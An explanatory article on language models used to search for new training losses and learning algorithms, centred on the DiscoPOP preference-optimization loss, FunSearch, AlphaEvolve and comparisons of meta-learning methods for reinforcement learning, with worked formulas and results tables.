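# Language models that search for new learning objectives and algorithms, and whether they could find new ways to decompose neural networks

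## How a language model searches for a learning algorithm

Automated algorithm discovery is a branch of machine learning in which software looks for better ways to train models. Since 2024, several research groups have used large language models to invent these methods. The language model writes a new training method as computer code, other software trains a model with it and scores the result, and the language model receives the score and writes another method. Such searches have improved methods for training language models and simulated robots, and for solving games such as poker. One search improved sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that researchers use to break a larger network into parts they can understand. Whether a search could find an entirely new way to break networks into parts is a harder question, and it depends partly on how these searches work.

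### One turn of the loop

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a measure of error called the loss function, or learning objective. For a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, the usual loss function is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class. If the network gave the right class a probability of 90%, its loss on that photograph is about 0.11. If it gave 10%, the loss is about 2.3. Changing the loss function changes what the network learns from the same photographs.

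*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used this task as a warm-up for a larger search over losses that train language models on human preferences. GPT-4 was the proposer, the language model that writes the candidates. Its first prompt contained the code for several established losses and the score each one achieved, and it replied with a new loss function in Python. A unit test, which is a short automatic test, checked, for example, that the output had the right shape. If the code failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. A valid loss was then used to train a model, which in the warm-up was a small image network trained for five passes over CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny labelled photographs. The network's accuracy on validation images was added to the prompt, and GPT-4 wrote the next candidate.

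GPT-4 began with label smoothing, an existing trick that sets the target for the right class a little below 100%. It tuned the amount of smoothing, tried a loss that uses squared error, and then combined the two, which raised accuracy again. The losses it found all beat plain cross-entropy. The best three carried over to other network architectures and to training runs of 100 passes through the data.

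Researchers call the training run the inner loop, and the proposing, scoring and selecting around it the outer loop. In symbols, the outer loop looks for the loss f that maximizes

E[ η(π) | train(f) ]

where π is the model that comes out of training with f, η is a measurement of how well π performs, and E is an average over the chance elements of training. A number called the random seed fixes those chance elements, such as the network's starting parameters, and the same code with another seed gives a somewhat different result. The measurement η is the search score. It need not resemble f at all. In the photograph example f is a smooth formula, so that gradient descent can lower it in small steps, while η simply counts right answers.

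A search can also keep the loss fixed and change the update rule, the procedure that turns data into changes to the parameters. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) did this for optimizers, the part of the update rule that decides how far each parameter moves at each step. Its seed program, the existing algorithm from which a search starts, was AdamW, a widely used optimizer. The interface, meaning the inputs and outputs of the code that the search may rewrite, was fixed. Each candidate received the parameters, the gradient, the learning rate and two variables for storing history, the same number that AdamW uses. This limit was meant to save memory, but it also ruled out any optimizer with three stored variables.

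The main hazard of this method is that candidates specialize in the tasks used to score them, as they did in the search by Chen and colleagues. That search scored candidates on miniature tasks that took under 20 minutes on one chip. The real uses could be more than 10,000 times larger, so Chen and colleagues also tracked the candidates on a task about 500 times the size of the miniature. In one run, the result on the larger task began to fall when the search was about 15% complete, while the search score kept rising. In another run, the decline began at about 90%. A search therefore needs a held-out test, which is a task or dataset that played no part in proposing or selecting candidates. Lu and colleagues only partly had one for their image losses, since the networks changed but the photographs came from the same collection.

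### Reinforcement learning in brief

Many of the searches concern reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a program that specifies how to update an agent's predictions and behaviour from its experience. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the total reward that follows a situation or action, often with later rewards counting for less. A value estimate is a prediction of the return from a given situation, and the advantage of an action is the return that followed it minus that prediction. If the value estimate was 10 and the agent went on to collect 13, the advantage is 3, and a typical algorithm makes the action more likely next time.

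Three algorithms often serve as seed programs:

- DQN (deep Q-network) learns to predict the return from each available action and mostly takes the action with the highest prediction. It suits problems with a short list of possible actions, such as Atari games.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly, with the advantage as its guide, and limits how far one update can move it.
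- SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a policy and a value estimate together on stored experience, and adds a bonus for keeping actions varied. It suits continuous controls such as the motors in a robot's joints.

DQN has the simplest loss of the three:

L = ( Q(s, a) − [ r + γ · max Q′(s′, a′) ] )²

Here Q(s, a) is the predicted return from action a in situation s, r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Q′ is an older copy of the same network, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. The loss is small when the prediction is close to the reward plus the discounted best prediction for the next situation. A search can replace any symbol in the formula.

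### A conversation or a population

In the procedure of Lu and colleagues, the outer loop is one conversation. Each candidate and its score stay in the prompt, so the proposer can see the whole history. This is easy to set up and suits a search of about a hundred candidates. But because every candidate comes from the same conversation, if the early ones go in a poor direction, the later ones may well follow.

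The other common design keeps a population of programs and favors the best ones when creating new programs. Google DeepMind's FunSearch established this design on problems in mathematics and computer science rather than on learning algorithms. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They wrote a fixed skeleton program for each problem and let the search rewrite only its central function. Each prompt shows the language model two earlier versions of that function, sorted by score, and the header of a third for it to complete. Software runs the result, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score. The stored programs are divided among "islands" that evolve independently. From time to time the system empties the worst half of the islands and refills each with a copy of a top program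 from a surviving island. This spreads good ideas without letting one family of programs take over at once. The language model never changes during the search. After about a million samples FunSearch had found, among other things, a larger eight-dimensional cap set (a set of points with no three in a line) than any known before.

FunSearch rewrites 10 to 20 lines of code, and each evaluation must finish within 20 minutes on one processor. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), loosens both limits. The user can mark blocks anywhere in a code file as open to change. The language model proposes edits as pairs of old and new text, and software applies them and scores the result. Quick tests remove weak candidates before longer tests begin. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch needed millions, so it can use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate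 a single candidate. Longer evaluations matter here because scoring a learning algorithm means training a model with it.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result involved changing a loss function. The task was to find recipes for multiplying matrices with as few multiplications as possible, and the seed program searched for them by gradient descent on a loss that measured how far a recipe was from correct. Over 15 successive edits, AlphaEvolve changed the optimizer, the starting values and the loss, adding a loss term that pulled the recipe's entries toward integers and half-integers. The evolved program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 algorithm needs when applied recursively. Anyone can check that recipe exactly, but a learning algorithm's measured score varies with the random seed.

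Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* that good solutions often have short descriptions as code, while mediocre ones may correspond to no simple program, so searching among programs avoids many of them. In their tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, the method did best when the score was smooth enough to climb by small improvements, and it sometimes struggled elsewhere. The strength of the language model also mattered. On an easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still cost less overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. Some runs that mixed in a weaker model beat runs with strong models alone, perhaps because the weaker one added variety. Open-source systems with the same basic design, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve,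 have since appeared.

### Searches before language models

Automated search for learning algorithms predates the use of language models. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started with empty programs and 65 basic mathematical operations, and evolved the programs through random mutation and selection. The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. It had to test thousands of programs per second on each processor core because good programs are so rare. Even for a trivial task, they can be as scarce as one in a trillion. The study used one set of tasks for searching, another for choosing the winner, and untouched test images plus three further datasets for the final comparison.

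Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, applied similar evolution to reinforcement-learning losses, which they wrote as graphs of at most 20 operations. From random starting points, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a textbook method. Starting from DQN, it produced two losses after about 20,000 programs. Both outperformed DQN and also worked on Atari games, which were unlike anything in the search. Their structure resembled fixes that researchers had recently proposed by hand. *Evolving Pareto-Optimal Actor-Critic Algorithms for Generalizability and Stability* (2022) describes a similar search that starts from SAC. The optimizer search of Chen and colleagues used 45 mathematical functions and about 3,000 chip-days. Its winning program was simplified into Lion, which keeps one running average where AdamW keeps two and moves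 every parameter by the same amount. When they instead drew two million programs at random, the best was clearly worse than AdamW.

A separate line of work stores the learning rule in the weights of a neural network. Examples include Evolved Policy Gradients (2018), LPG (2020) and DiscoRL (2025). These rules can work well, but they are hard to read. Chen and colleagues add that neural optimizers are usually trained on a few small tasks and transfer poorly to much larger models.

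With a language model proposing candidates, a person no longer has to design a list of permitted operations, because the candidates are ordinary code. A model trained on the literature can also make informed edits, such as suggesting label smoothing on its first attempt. Random mutation is so wasteful that, by the end of the Lion searches, about 70% of the statements in the programs had no effect on the output. But the language model's knowledge makes it harder to tell whether a result is new. Romera-Paredes and colleagues could argue that their results were new because they surpassed the best known answers to open problems, so the model could not have retrieved them from its training data. A higher score for a loss function doesn't show that the loss is new, since it may be a published one that nobody had tried in that setting.

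A related kind of search looks for reward functions rather than learning algorithms. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote reward functions for simulated robots, with 16 candidates in each of five rounds. For a robot hand turning an object, its code rewarded the right orientation and fingertips close to the object, and penalized fast spinning. GPT-4's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. But a reward about fingertips is useless to a walking robot, and the learning algorithm was always PPO with the same settings. A general learning objective uses quantities that any task supplies, such as rewards and value estimates, so it can at least be tried on tasks outside the search.

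### Breaking a network into parts

The search that improved sparse autoencoders had a different kind of target. A trained network consists of unlabeled numbers. The neuron is the natural part to study, but one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. A layer with m neurons can have at most m directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores more features than that, some of their directions overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up traces of others. The network can still work well as long as few features are active at once. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that mixed neurons do not prove superposition, since features at right angles also produce them if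 their directions don't line up with the neurons.

A decomposition method splits a network's activations or parameters into parts that people can study separately. Dictionary learning, the most common approach, approximates each data vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this for another network's activations, the values that its neurons take on a given input. If h is the vector of activations at one layer, the SAE's encoder computes

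z = σ(Uh + b)

where U is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset and σ, in the basic version, turns negative numbers into zero. The vector z is the sparse code. It has many more entries than h, most of them zero on any one input, and each entry is a latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

ĥ = Dz + c

Each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and c is another offset. Training minimizes, on average over many inputs,

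L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the latents, weighted by λ. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild h perfectly by copying each neuron into one or two latents, which would explain nothing. The penalty makes the solution with the lowest loss use few latents at a time. The columns of D are fixed at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and stretching the columns to compensate. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a latent and try to say what it stands for. Newer designs mostly change how the SAE enforces sparsity.

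A low loss does not show that the latents match features the network uses. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. An automated search could therefore improve such a score without revealing anything more about the network.

Novelty needs to be graded separately from the score, and three grades are enough. A variant is a known method with an adjustment, such as an SAE with a slightly different sparsity penalty or label smoothing with a new setting. A recombination joins known parts in a new way, such as GPT-4's combination of smoothed cross-entropy and squared error. A new unit is a different kind of part to decompose networks into. Examples are the move from neurons to latents and parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights instead of its activations. The grade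 depends on how a method compares with the published literature, not with the seed program. AutoML-Zero, for example, started from an empty program and found gradient descent, which was very different from its seed but had been known to the field for decades. A higher grade does not imply a higher score, since a variant can bring a large gain and a new unit might well do badly at first on evaluations designed for the old one.

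## Preference-optimization losses written by GPT-4

After a first test on photographs, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 100 candidate losses for preference optimization, the stage of training that moves a language model toward the answers people prefer. The best-known, DiscoPOP (Discovered Preference Optimization), ranked sixth in the search. The loss that ranked first did worse than the standard loss on a new set of questions.

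### From preferences to a loss

The training data are preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt x, a response y_w that a rater preferred, and a response y_l that the rater rejected. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses these pairs in two stages. First, a reward model learns to give each response a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring y_w is

P = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

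where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Second, reinforcement learning trains the language model π to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting version, the reference model π_ref. A number β sets how strongly the reference model pulls it back.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023, needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. The second stage has an exact solution:

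π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. The difference in reward is then βρ, where

ρ = log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

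Suppose that during training the log-probability of the preferred response rises from −42 to −40, and that of the rejected response falls from −48 to −50. Then ρ = 2 − (−2) = 4. Substituting βρ into the formula for P and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss, log(1 + exp(−βρ)).

That logistic curve is only one possible choice. Other researchers had already pointed out that many methods fit one template, which is to minimize the average of f(βρ) over the preference pairs. With u standing for βρ, three well-known choices are:

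- DPO: f(u) = log(1 + exp(−u)), which keeps falling as u grows.
- IPO (identity preference optimization): f(u) = (u − 1)², which is lowest at u = 1 and rises again beyond it.
- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration): f(u) = max(0, 1 − u), which stays at zero once u reaches 1.

In the example above, with β = 0.05, u is 0.2 and the losses are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.80. All three functions are convex, meaning a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph.

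### What GPT-4 could change

GPT-4 had to write a Python function that took the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair, under the model in training and under the reference model, and returned one loss value per pair. GPT-4 could add constants, but β stayed at 0.05. The prompt described GPT-4 as deeply familiar with classification losses and encouraged it to draw on the literature.

This interface allows slightly more than the template, because a function of the four log-probabilities doesn't have to combine them into ρ. Some candidates also used averages or variances over a batch, the small group of pairs processed together. But the function received no text, no response lengths and no measure of training progress. In one run, GPT-4 proposed a loss that would begin mostly logistic and shift toward SLiC's hinge shape as training went on. The loss had no input for time, so it used the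 size of ρ instead, and it scored below the standard DPO loss. GPT-4 wrote another candidate to discount older examples, but the code weighted pairs by their position within a batch, which normally has nothing to do with age.

Lu and colleagues also varied the outer loop on the photograph task. It made little difference how randomly GPT-4 sampled, whether the prompt sorted earlier candidates by score, or whether it included failed code. But when the prompt left out the scores, GPT-4 found weaker losses and stopped refining its earlier ideas.

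### About 100 candidates

For the main search, Lu and colleagues used each candidate loss to train the same starting model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma already trained to follow instructions, on about 7,000 preference pairs. Each run took about 30 minutes on eight GPUs, so 100 candidates took roughly 400 GPU-hours, not counting evaluation.

The search scored candidate losses on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 0 to 10, so GPT-4 both proposed the losses and graded the results. The score is the average of 160 grades, so one extra point on one answer raises it by about 0.006. DPO scored 7.888. The top candidate, DBAQL (dynamic blended adaptive quantile loss), scored 7.978, which is about 14 more total points than DPO out of a possible 1,600. DiscoPOP scored 7.916, or four or five more points than DPO.

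These gains are weak evidence of a better loss, because two models trained with the same loss can differ by about as much. Lu and colleagues also scored the official DPO version of this model, which other developers had trained with essentially the same recipe. It scored 7.810, a difference of 0.078 from their own DPO model and almost as much as DBAQL gained over DPO.

In a published log of one run, GPT-4 first proposed the logistic loss with a margin, which scored 7.709, and then the sum of the logistic and hinge losses, which scored 7.738. It later borrowed from focal loss, a method from object detection that emphasizes hard examples, and reached 7.841. It sometimes described these results wrongly, writing that the first candidate had beaten the hinge and IPO losses, which had scored 7.881 and 7.840, and that the second had slightly beaten DPO.

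Label smoothing, which had helped with photographs, scored only 6.425. GPT-4 commented that the technique might not suit the task, but its code contained a mistake. The code averaged a loss with a target of 0.9 and a loss with a target of 0, which is equivalent to a single loss with a target of 0.45. This trained the model to lean slightly toward the rejected response. The unit test did not catch the mistake, which led the search to drop the idea.

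Two steps later GPT-4 wrote PADLL (performance adaptive decay logistic loss), which scored 7.941. PADLL is the DPO loss multiplied by 0.9, or by 0.45 if ρ is negative. GPT-4 halved the weight for negative ρ because pairs the model ranks against the label might be outliers or errors.

### Held-out tests

Lu and colleagues then tested seven of the discovered losses on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of single-turn instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with GPT-4's answer to the same instruction, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favor long answers. The instructions were new, but the starting model and training data were the same as in the search, and the judge was closely related to the one that produced the search score.

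| Loss | MT-Bench (search score) | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, retrained | 7.888 | 11.23% | 12.81% |
| DPO, official model | 7.810 | 11.99% | 14.73% |
| SLiC | 7.881 | 10.67% | 13.16% |
| KTO | 7.603 | 12.57% | 13.58% |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68% | 11.41% |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.11% | 13.63% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07% | 14.89% |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63% | 15.55% |
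| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27% | 12.26% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21% | 14.78% |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15% | 10.67% |

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) is another human-designed loss, and GPT-4 wrote the losses in the last seven rows. The standard errors are about 1 point for the plain win rate and 0.7 for the length-controlled one. They reflect the sample of questions but not the variation between training runs.

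The search score predicted these results poorly. DBAQL had the highest search score but fell below DPO on AlpacaEval, as did three other discovered losses on the plain win rate. KTO had the lowest search score in the table but beat DPO. DiscoPOP's plain win rate was about two points above DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was 14.78%, against 14.73% for the official DPO model.

DiscoPOP's best result came from a comparison with the starting model rather than with GPT-4. Its length-controlled win rate against the starting model was 65.2%, compared with 63.3% for the retrained DPO model, with standard errors of about 0.3. The official DPO model got 59.9% on the same test, so the gap between the two DPO models (3.4 points) was larger than the gap between DiscoPOP and the retrained DPO model (1.9 points).

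DBAQL's poor result is hard to explain from its code. The code computes the "adaptive quantile" in the method's name but never uses it. The loss is therefore a mixture of the logistic loss and the exponential loss, exp(−u), in which the logistic share grows with the variance of ρ across the batch. Once two pairs in a batch differ by about 3 in ρ, the logistic share is 99%, and the formula is nearly DPO with β at 0.056 instead of 0.05. Yet DBAQL's length-controlled win rate against the starting model was 54.4%, nine points below DPO's. Either the first steps of training matter a great deal, or training runs with almost the same loss can produce models with very different win rates.

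DiscoPOP showed no clear gain over DPO in a second test, on summarization. Lu and colleagues trained the same starting model with each loss on about 8,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, and GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with the ones people had preferred. The DPO model won 88.3% of these comparisons and the DiscoPOP model 87.6%, or 82.8% and 81.9% after the length correction. Both beat the starting model's summaries a little over half the time.

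The third test used different data and trained a much smaller model, GPT-2, to finish movie reviews in a positive tone. A separate classifier scored the tone, and the researchers also measured how far the model had drifted from its reference version. At β values from 0.025 to 0.1, DiscoPOP scored higher than DPO with less drift. At β values of 0.01 and below, or 2.5 and above, it failed to train the model properly.

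### The DiscoPOP loss by hand

GPT-4 called this loss the log ratio modulated loss. With u = βρ, the formula is

f(u) = (1 − g) · log(1 + exp(−u)) + g · exp(−u), where g = σ(u / τ) and τ = 0.05

As u increases, g switches f from DPO's logistic loss to the exponential loss. At u = −1, g is σ(−20), or about two billionths, so f is almost exactly the logistic value, 1.313. At u = 0, g is one half, so f = 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.847. At u = 1, g is almost exactly 1, so f ≈ exp(−1) = 0.368.

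| u = βρ | g | Logistic loss | Exponential loss | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.000 | 1.313 | 2.718 | 1.313 |
| −0.119 | 0.085 | 0.754 | 1.126 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.847 |
| 0.072 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.313 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

The loss f is not convex, because f(0) is 0.847, which exceeds 0.841, the average of f(−1) and f(1). The exponential curve always lies above the logistic one. Both curves fall as u increases, but near zero the switch moves from the logistic curve to the exponential one faster than either falls. The loss therefore rises between a local minimum at u = −0.119 and a local maximum at u = 0.072.

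Every pair starts on that rising stretch, because ρ is zero when the model is still identical to its reference. The slope there is about +0.78, so the first step of gradient descent lowers ρ, although fitting the labels requires raising it. For pairs past the hump, the loss falls exponentially and pulls the model toward the preferred response more strongly than DPO does. At u = 1, the slope is −0.37 for DiscoPOP and −0.27 for DPO. Lu and colleagues suggest that the initial push in the wrong direction may act as a kind of curriculum or add useful randomness. They also found that DiscoPOP was the least accurate of four losses at telling preferred from rejected responses in evaluation data, although its MT-Bench score was higher than DPO's.

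The failures in the movie-review test are consistent with this shape. The hump lies at ρ = 1.44 when β is 0.05 and at ρ = 7.2 when β is 0.01, so at the lower β, pairs must reach a much higher ρ before the loss begins to favor the preferred response. The model trained at β = 0.01 wrote mostly negative reviews, and the researchers think it was stuck in the dip. At β = 2.5, where the slope in ρ is 50 times as steep as at 0.05, the loss spiked and the model collapsed.

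Part of the sensitivity to β comes from a mistake in GPT-4's code, which applied the switch to ρ without first multiplying ρ by β. GPT-4 made similar mistakes in four other losses. The search never varied β, so the scores could not reveal these mistakes. Lu and colleagues corrected the formulas by hand and added τ so that the losses behave as before when β is 0.05.

### Can the dip catch bad labels?

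Human preference labels are often wrong or close to arbitrary, and a loss that gives less weight to such pairs could help. Lu and colleagues suggest that DiscoPOP's dip might hold noisy pairs in place rather than force the model to fit them. They checked this on the movie-review data, where a classifier had scored every response. In the 1.35% of training pairs that fell between the bottom of the dip and the top of the hump, the two responses differed by 0.98 on average in the classifier's score, compared with 3.9 in all other pairs, so they were harder to tell apart.

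This is weaker support than it looks. About 6% of the pairs lay below the dip, where the model strongly favored the rejected response, but these pairs were also close, with an average difference of 1.14, compared with 4.09 for the 92% above the hump. (The published table swaps these two averages, but only this arrangement reproduces the overall average of 3.86.) A model seems to rank pairs against their labels mostly when the two responses are similar, as one would expect with any reasonable loss. There is also some doubt about which pairs the researchers counted, because they report the turning points as −2.37 and 1.44 for βρ, while the formula gives those values only for βρ/τ. Training on deliberately mislabeled pairs would be a more direct test.

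*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) approaches the same problem more theoretically and also arrives at non-convex losses. A loss is symmetric if f(u) + f(−u) is the same for every u. The simplest example is σ(−u), which levels off for pairs the model ranks strongly against the label, so a wrong label gradually loses its influence. DiscoPOP is not symmetric, since the sum is 1.68 at u = 1 and 2.26 at u = 2. It is the same as DPO for pairs ranked strongly against the label, so a wrong label there keeps its full influence. Any protection from the dip is limited to pairs with u near zero.

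### How DiscoPOP was chosen

DBAQL had the best search score, but Lu and colleagues chose their winner after held-out tests, in which DiscoPOP and PADLL both did consistently well. They picked DiscoPOP for its performance and its unconventional properties. *llm squared*, a blog post from Sakana AI, where two of the researchers worked, also cites DiscoPOP's strong results across benchmarks. PADLL was a strong candidate too, with a higher plain win rate on AlpacaEval and better results on three of the four summarization measures.

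DiscoPOP's 13.21% is probably optimistic. The test that produced it also helped to select DiscoPOP, so it was not a held-out test, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

DiscoPOP recombines existing functions. It blends DPO's logistic loss with the exponential loss, an old classification loss, using sigmoid weights, which are a standard way to blend two functions. PADLL is a variant of DPO. In reusing earlier work, GPT-4 was roughly following its prompt, which included an instruction to reference earlier literature where possible. DiscoPOP's dip and hump are unusual, and they result from how sharply the weights shift between the two losses. The researchers were surprised to see them when they plotted the loss. Comments in GPT-4's code describe a blend that depends on the log ratio and don't mention non-convexity.

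The result doesn't seem to depend on GPT-4. Sakana AI reports that Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 could also write suitable losses. A later comparison of automated methods reused the pipeline for reinforcement learning.

### Later comparisons

Independent tests of DiscoPOP are scarce. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a tool in a widely used training library, lists it among about a dozen losses that users can select, though the default is still the ordinary DPO loss. Its description of DiscoPOP gives only the results of Lu and colleagues.

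The closest related study, *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024), is by a group that includes one of the DiscoPOP researchers. They searched for preference losses on simulated robots, where the simulator supplies the true reward and no language model has to judge the result. They represented the loss with small neural networks, and at each step they made 256 altered copies of it and trained an agent with each. Doing this with a 7-billion-parameter model, at 30 minutes per run, would take far too much compute. They also forced the networks to compute only increasing functions, so their search could not have found a loss with DiscoPOP's hump, which GPT-4 could write because it was free to write any code.

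For noisy data and data of mixed quality, Alfano and colleagues found losses that clearly beat the existing ones they tested. The main difference was that the new losses kept pushing the model long after it had come to favor the preferred response. DiscoPOP's exponential side does something similar. They then hand-designed a loss for language models that shifts during training from imitating good responses to comparing pairs, and it beat their baselines. This loss takes the fraction of training completed as an input, which GPT-4 lacked when it tried a similar idea.

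Other losses from human researchers use inputs that GPT-4's function did not have. SimPO adjusts for the length of each response. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a term for a third response, the one the reference model gives when it always picks the most likely next word. This method beat DPO, SimPO and AlphaDPO on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate for both models tested, but the comparison did not include DiscoPOP. *RePO* (2025) reports that a simple loss built on max(0, ·), the function used in SLiC's hinge loss, beat the best competing method by 0.2 to 2.8 points on the same measure. Its baselines included DPO, IPO and SimPO.

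The scores in these later studies are much higher than DiscoPOP's. The 2026 penalty method, for example, reached a length-controlled rate of 46.35%, against DiscoPOP's 14.78%, but it started from a Llama 3 model and DiscoPOP from Gemma, so comparing the two scores doesn't establish which loss is better.

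## Language-model proposals compared with other automated methods

The DiscoPOP study compared GPT-4's losses with human-designed losses, so it could not show whether a language model does better than other automated methods. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this for reinforcement learning in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* They used several methods to learn the same parts of an algorithm, then trained agents with each result on the outer-loop tasks and on new ones.

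### The methods

- Black-box learning stores the rule in the weights of a neural network. The outer loop usually adjusts the weights with evolution strategies, training an agent with each of 64 slightly altered copies of the network, much as Alfano and colleagues did with 256.
- Distillation trains a second network to reproduce the first one's outputs on made-up inputs. The second network is either the same size or half as wide. Imitation can smooth away quirks that suit only the original tasks.
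- Symbolic distillation searches for a formula that reproduces the network's outputs. Goldie and colleagues did not evolve formulas directly, because each candidate would have needed its own reinforcement-learning run.
- In language-model proposal, OpenAI's o3-mini writes code in a conversation modeled on the DiscoPOP search. The prompt contains a seed program, its score and a description of every input.

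Evolution strategies estimate the direction of improvement for weights θ as

(1/σ) · E[ F(θ + σε) · ε ]

where ε is random noise, σ sets its size and F is the return of an agent trained with the altered weights. Copies with high returns pull θ toward their own noise. For one target Goldie and colleagues used meta-gradients instead, which differentiate the agent's reward through the agent's own updates to find how a small change in the rule would have altered the outcome.

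### The targets

Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) replaces the part of PPO that limits how far one update can move the policy. An update of this kind maximizes the average of

r · A − D(r, A)

where A is the advantage of an action and r is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. D is the drift function, a penalty for moving too far. It must never be negative, and at r = 1 both its value and its slope must be zero. As *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) explains, algorithms of this form provably improve at every step and converge to the best possible return in the limit. PPO's drift function is

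D = max( 0, (r − clip(r)) · A )

where clip keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. If A = 2 and r rises to 1.5, the first term is 3 and the penalty is 0.6, which leaves 2.4. That is the same total as at r = 1.2, so the update gains nothing by going further. LPO puts a small neural network in place of this formula. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), a network trained only on one simulated robot beat PPO on most of the others. The researchers then studied its shape and wrote a short formula that reproduced its main features. They called the formula DPO, but it has no connection with the preference loss of that name.

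Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) replaces more of the algorithm. The agent outputs a policy and a vector y whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. A recurrent network produces targets for both. It processes a stretch of experience backward, carrying information from step to step, so the targets for each step can depend on what happened later. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, which introduced LPG, reports that the rule learned an alternative to value estimates and worked on Atari games after training on toy tasks.

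OPEN (Optimisation for Plasticity, Exploration and Non-stationarity) is a learned optimizer. For each parameter, it receives the parameter's value, its gradient and six running averages of past gradients. It also receives a random number, overall training progress, progress on the current batch, the depth of the layer, and dormancy, which is the neuron's share of its layer's activity. The gradient and each average are split into size and sign, which makes 20 inputs in total. Goldie and colleagues tested a feed-forward version, which has no memory, and a recurrent one. The remaining target, No Features, is an optimizer that receives only the parameter, the gradient and the six averages.

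The outer loop used either Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, or four miniature Atari games together. The ten test tasks were those five plus three other simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and a survival game called Craftax-Classic. LPG instead learned on small grid worlds and was tested on the miniature Atari games. Each test used 16 random seeds, but each outer loop ran only once, so a lucky or unlucky search could change the ranking.

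### What o3-mini did well

| Target | Seed program | On the search tasks | On other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | PPO | o3-mini well below the neural network | o3-mini best |
| No Features | Gradient descent | o3-mini best by far | o3-mini best by far |
| OPEN, feed-forward | Gradient descent | o3-mini failed | o3-mini failed |
| OPEN, recurrent | Adam | Neural network strong | o3-mini above the neural network |
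| LPG | None available | No o3-mini run | No o3-mini run |

Goldie and colleagues explain the LPO result by noting that o3-mini's functions are close to PPO, which already works across many tasks. The function from the Ant search was o3-mini's first working candidate. It scored 0.975, compared with 0.970 for PPO, and no later candidate scored higher. Two of the next candidates scored 0.941 and 0.630.

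The functions are less like PPO than this explanation suggests. The one from Ant applies a penalty of |A| · (ln r − 0.2)² when the advantage is positive and ln r exceeds 0.2. In the earlier example, with A = 2 and r = 1.5, this penalty is 0.08, compared with 0.6 for PPO. As r rises, the penalty grows at most about 60% as fast as r · A, so it slows the update but never stops it. When the advantage is negative, the function stops the update once r falls to about 0.6, whereas PPO stops it at 0.8.

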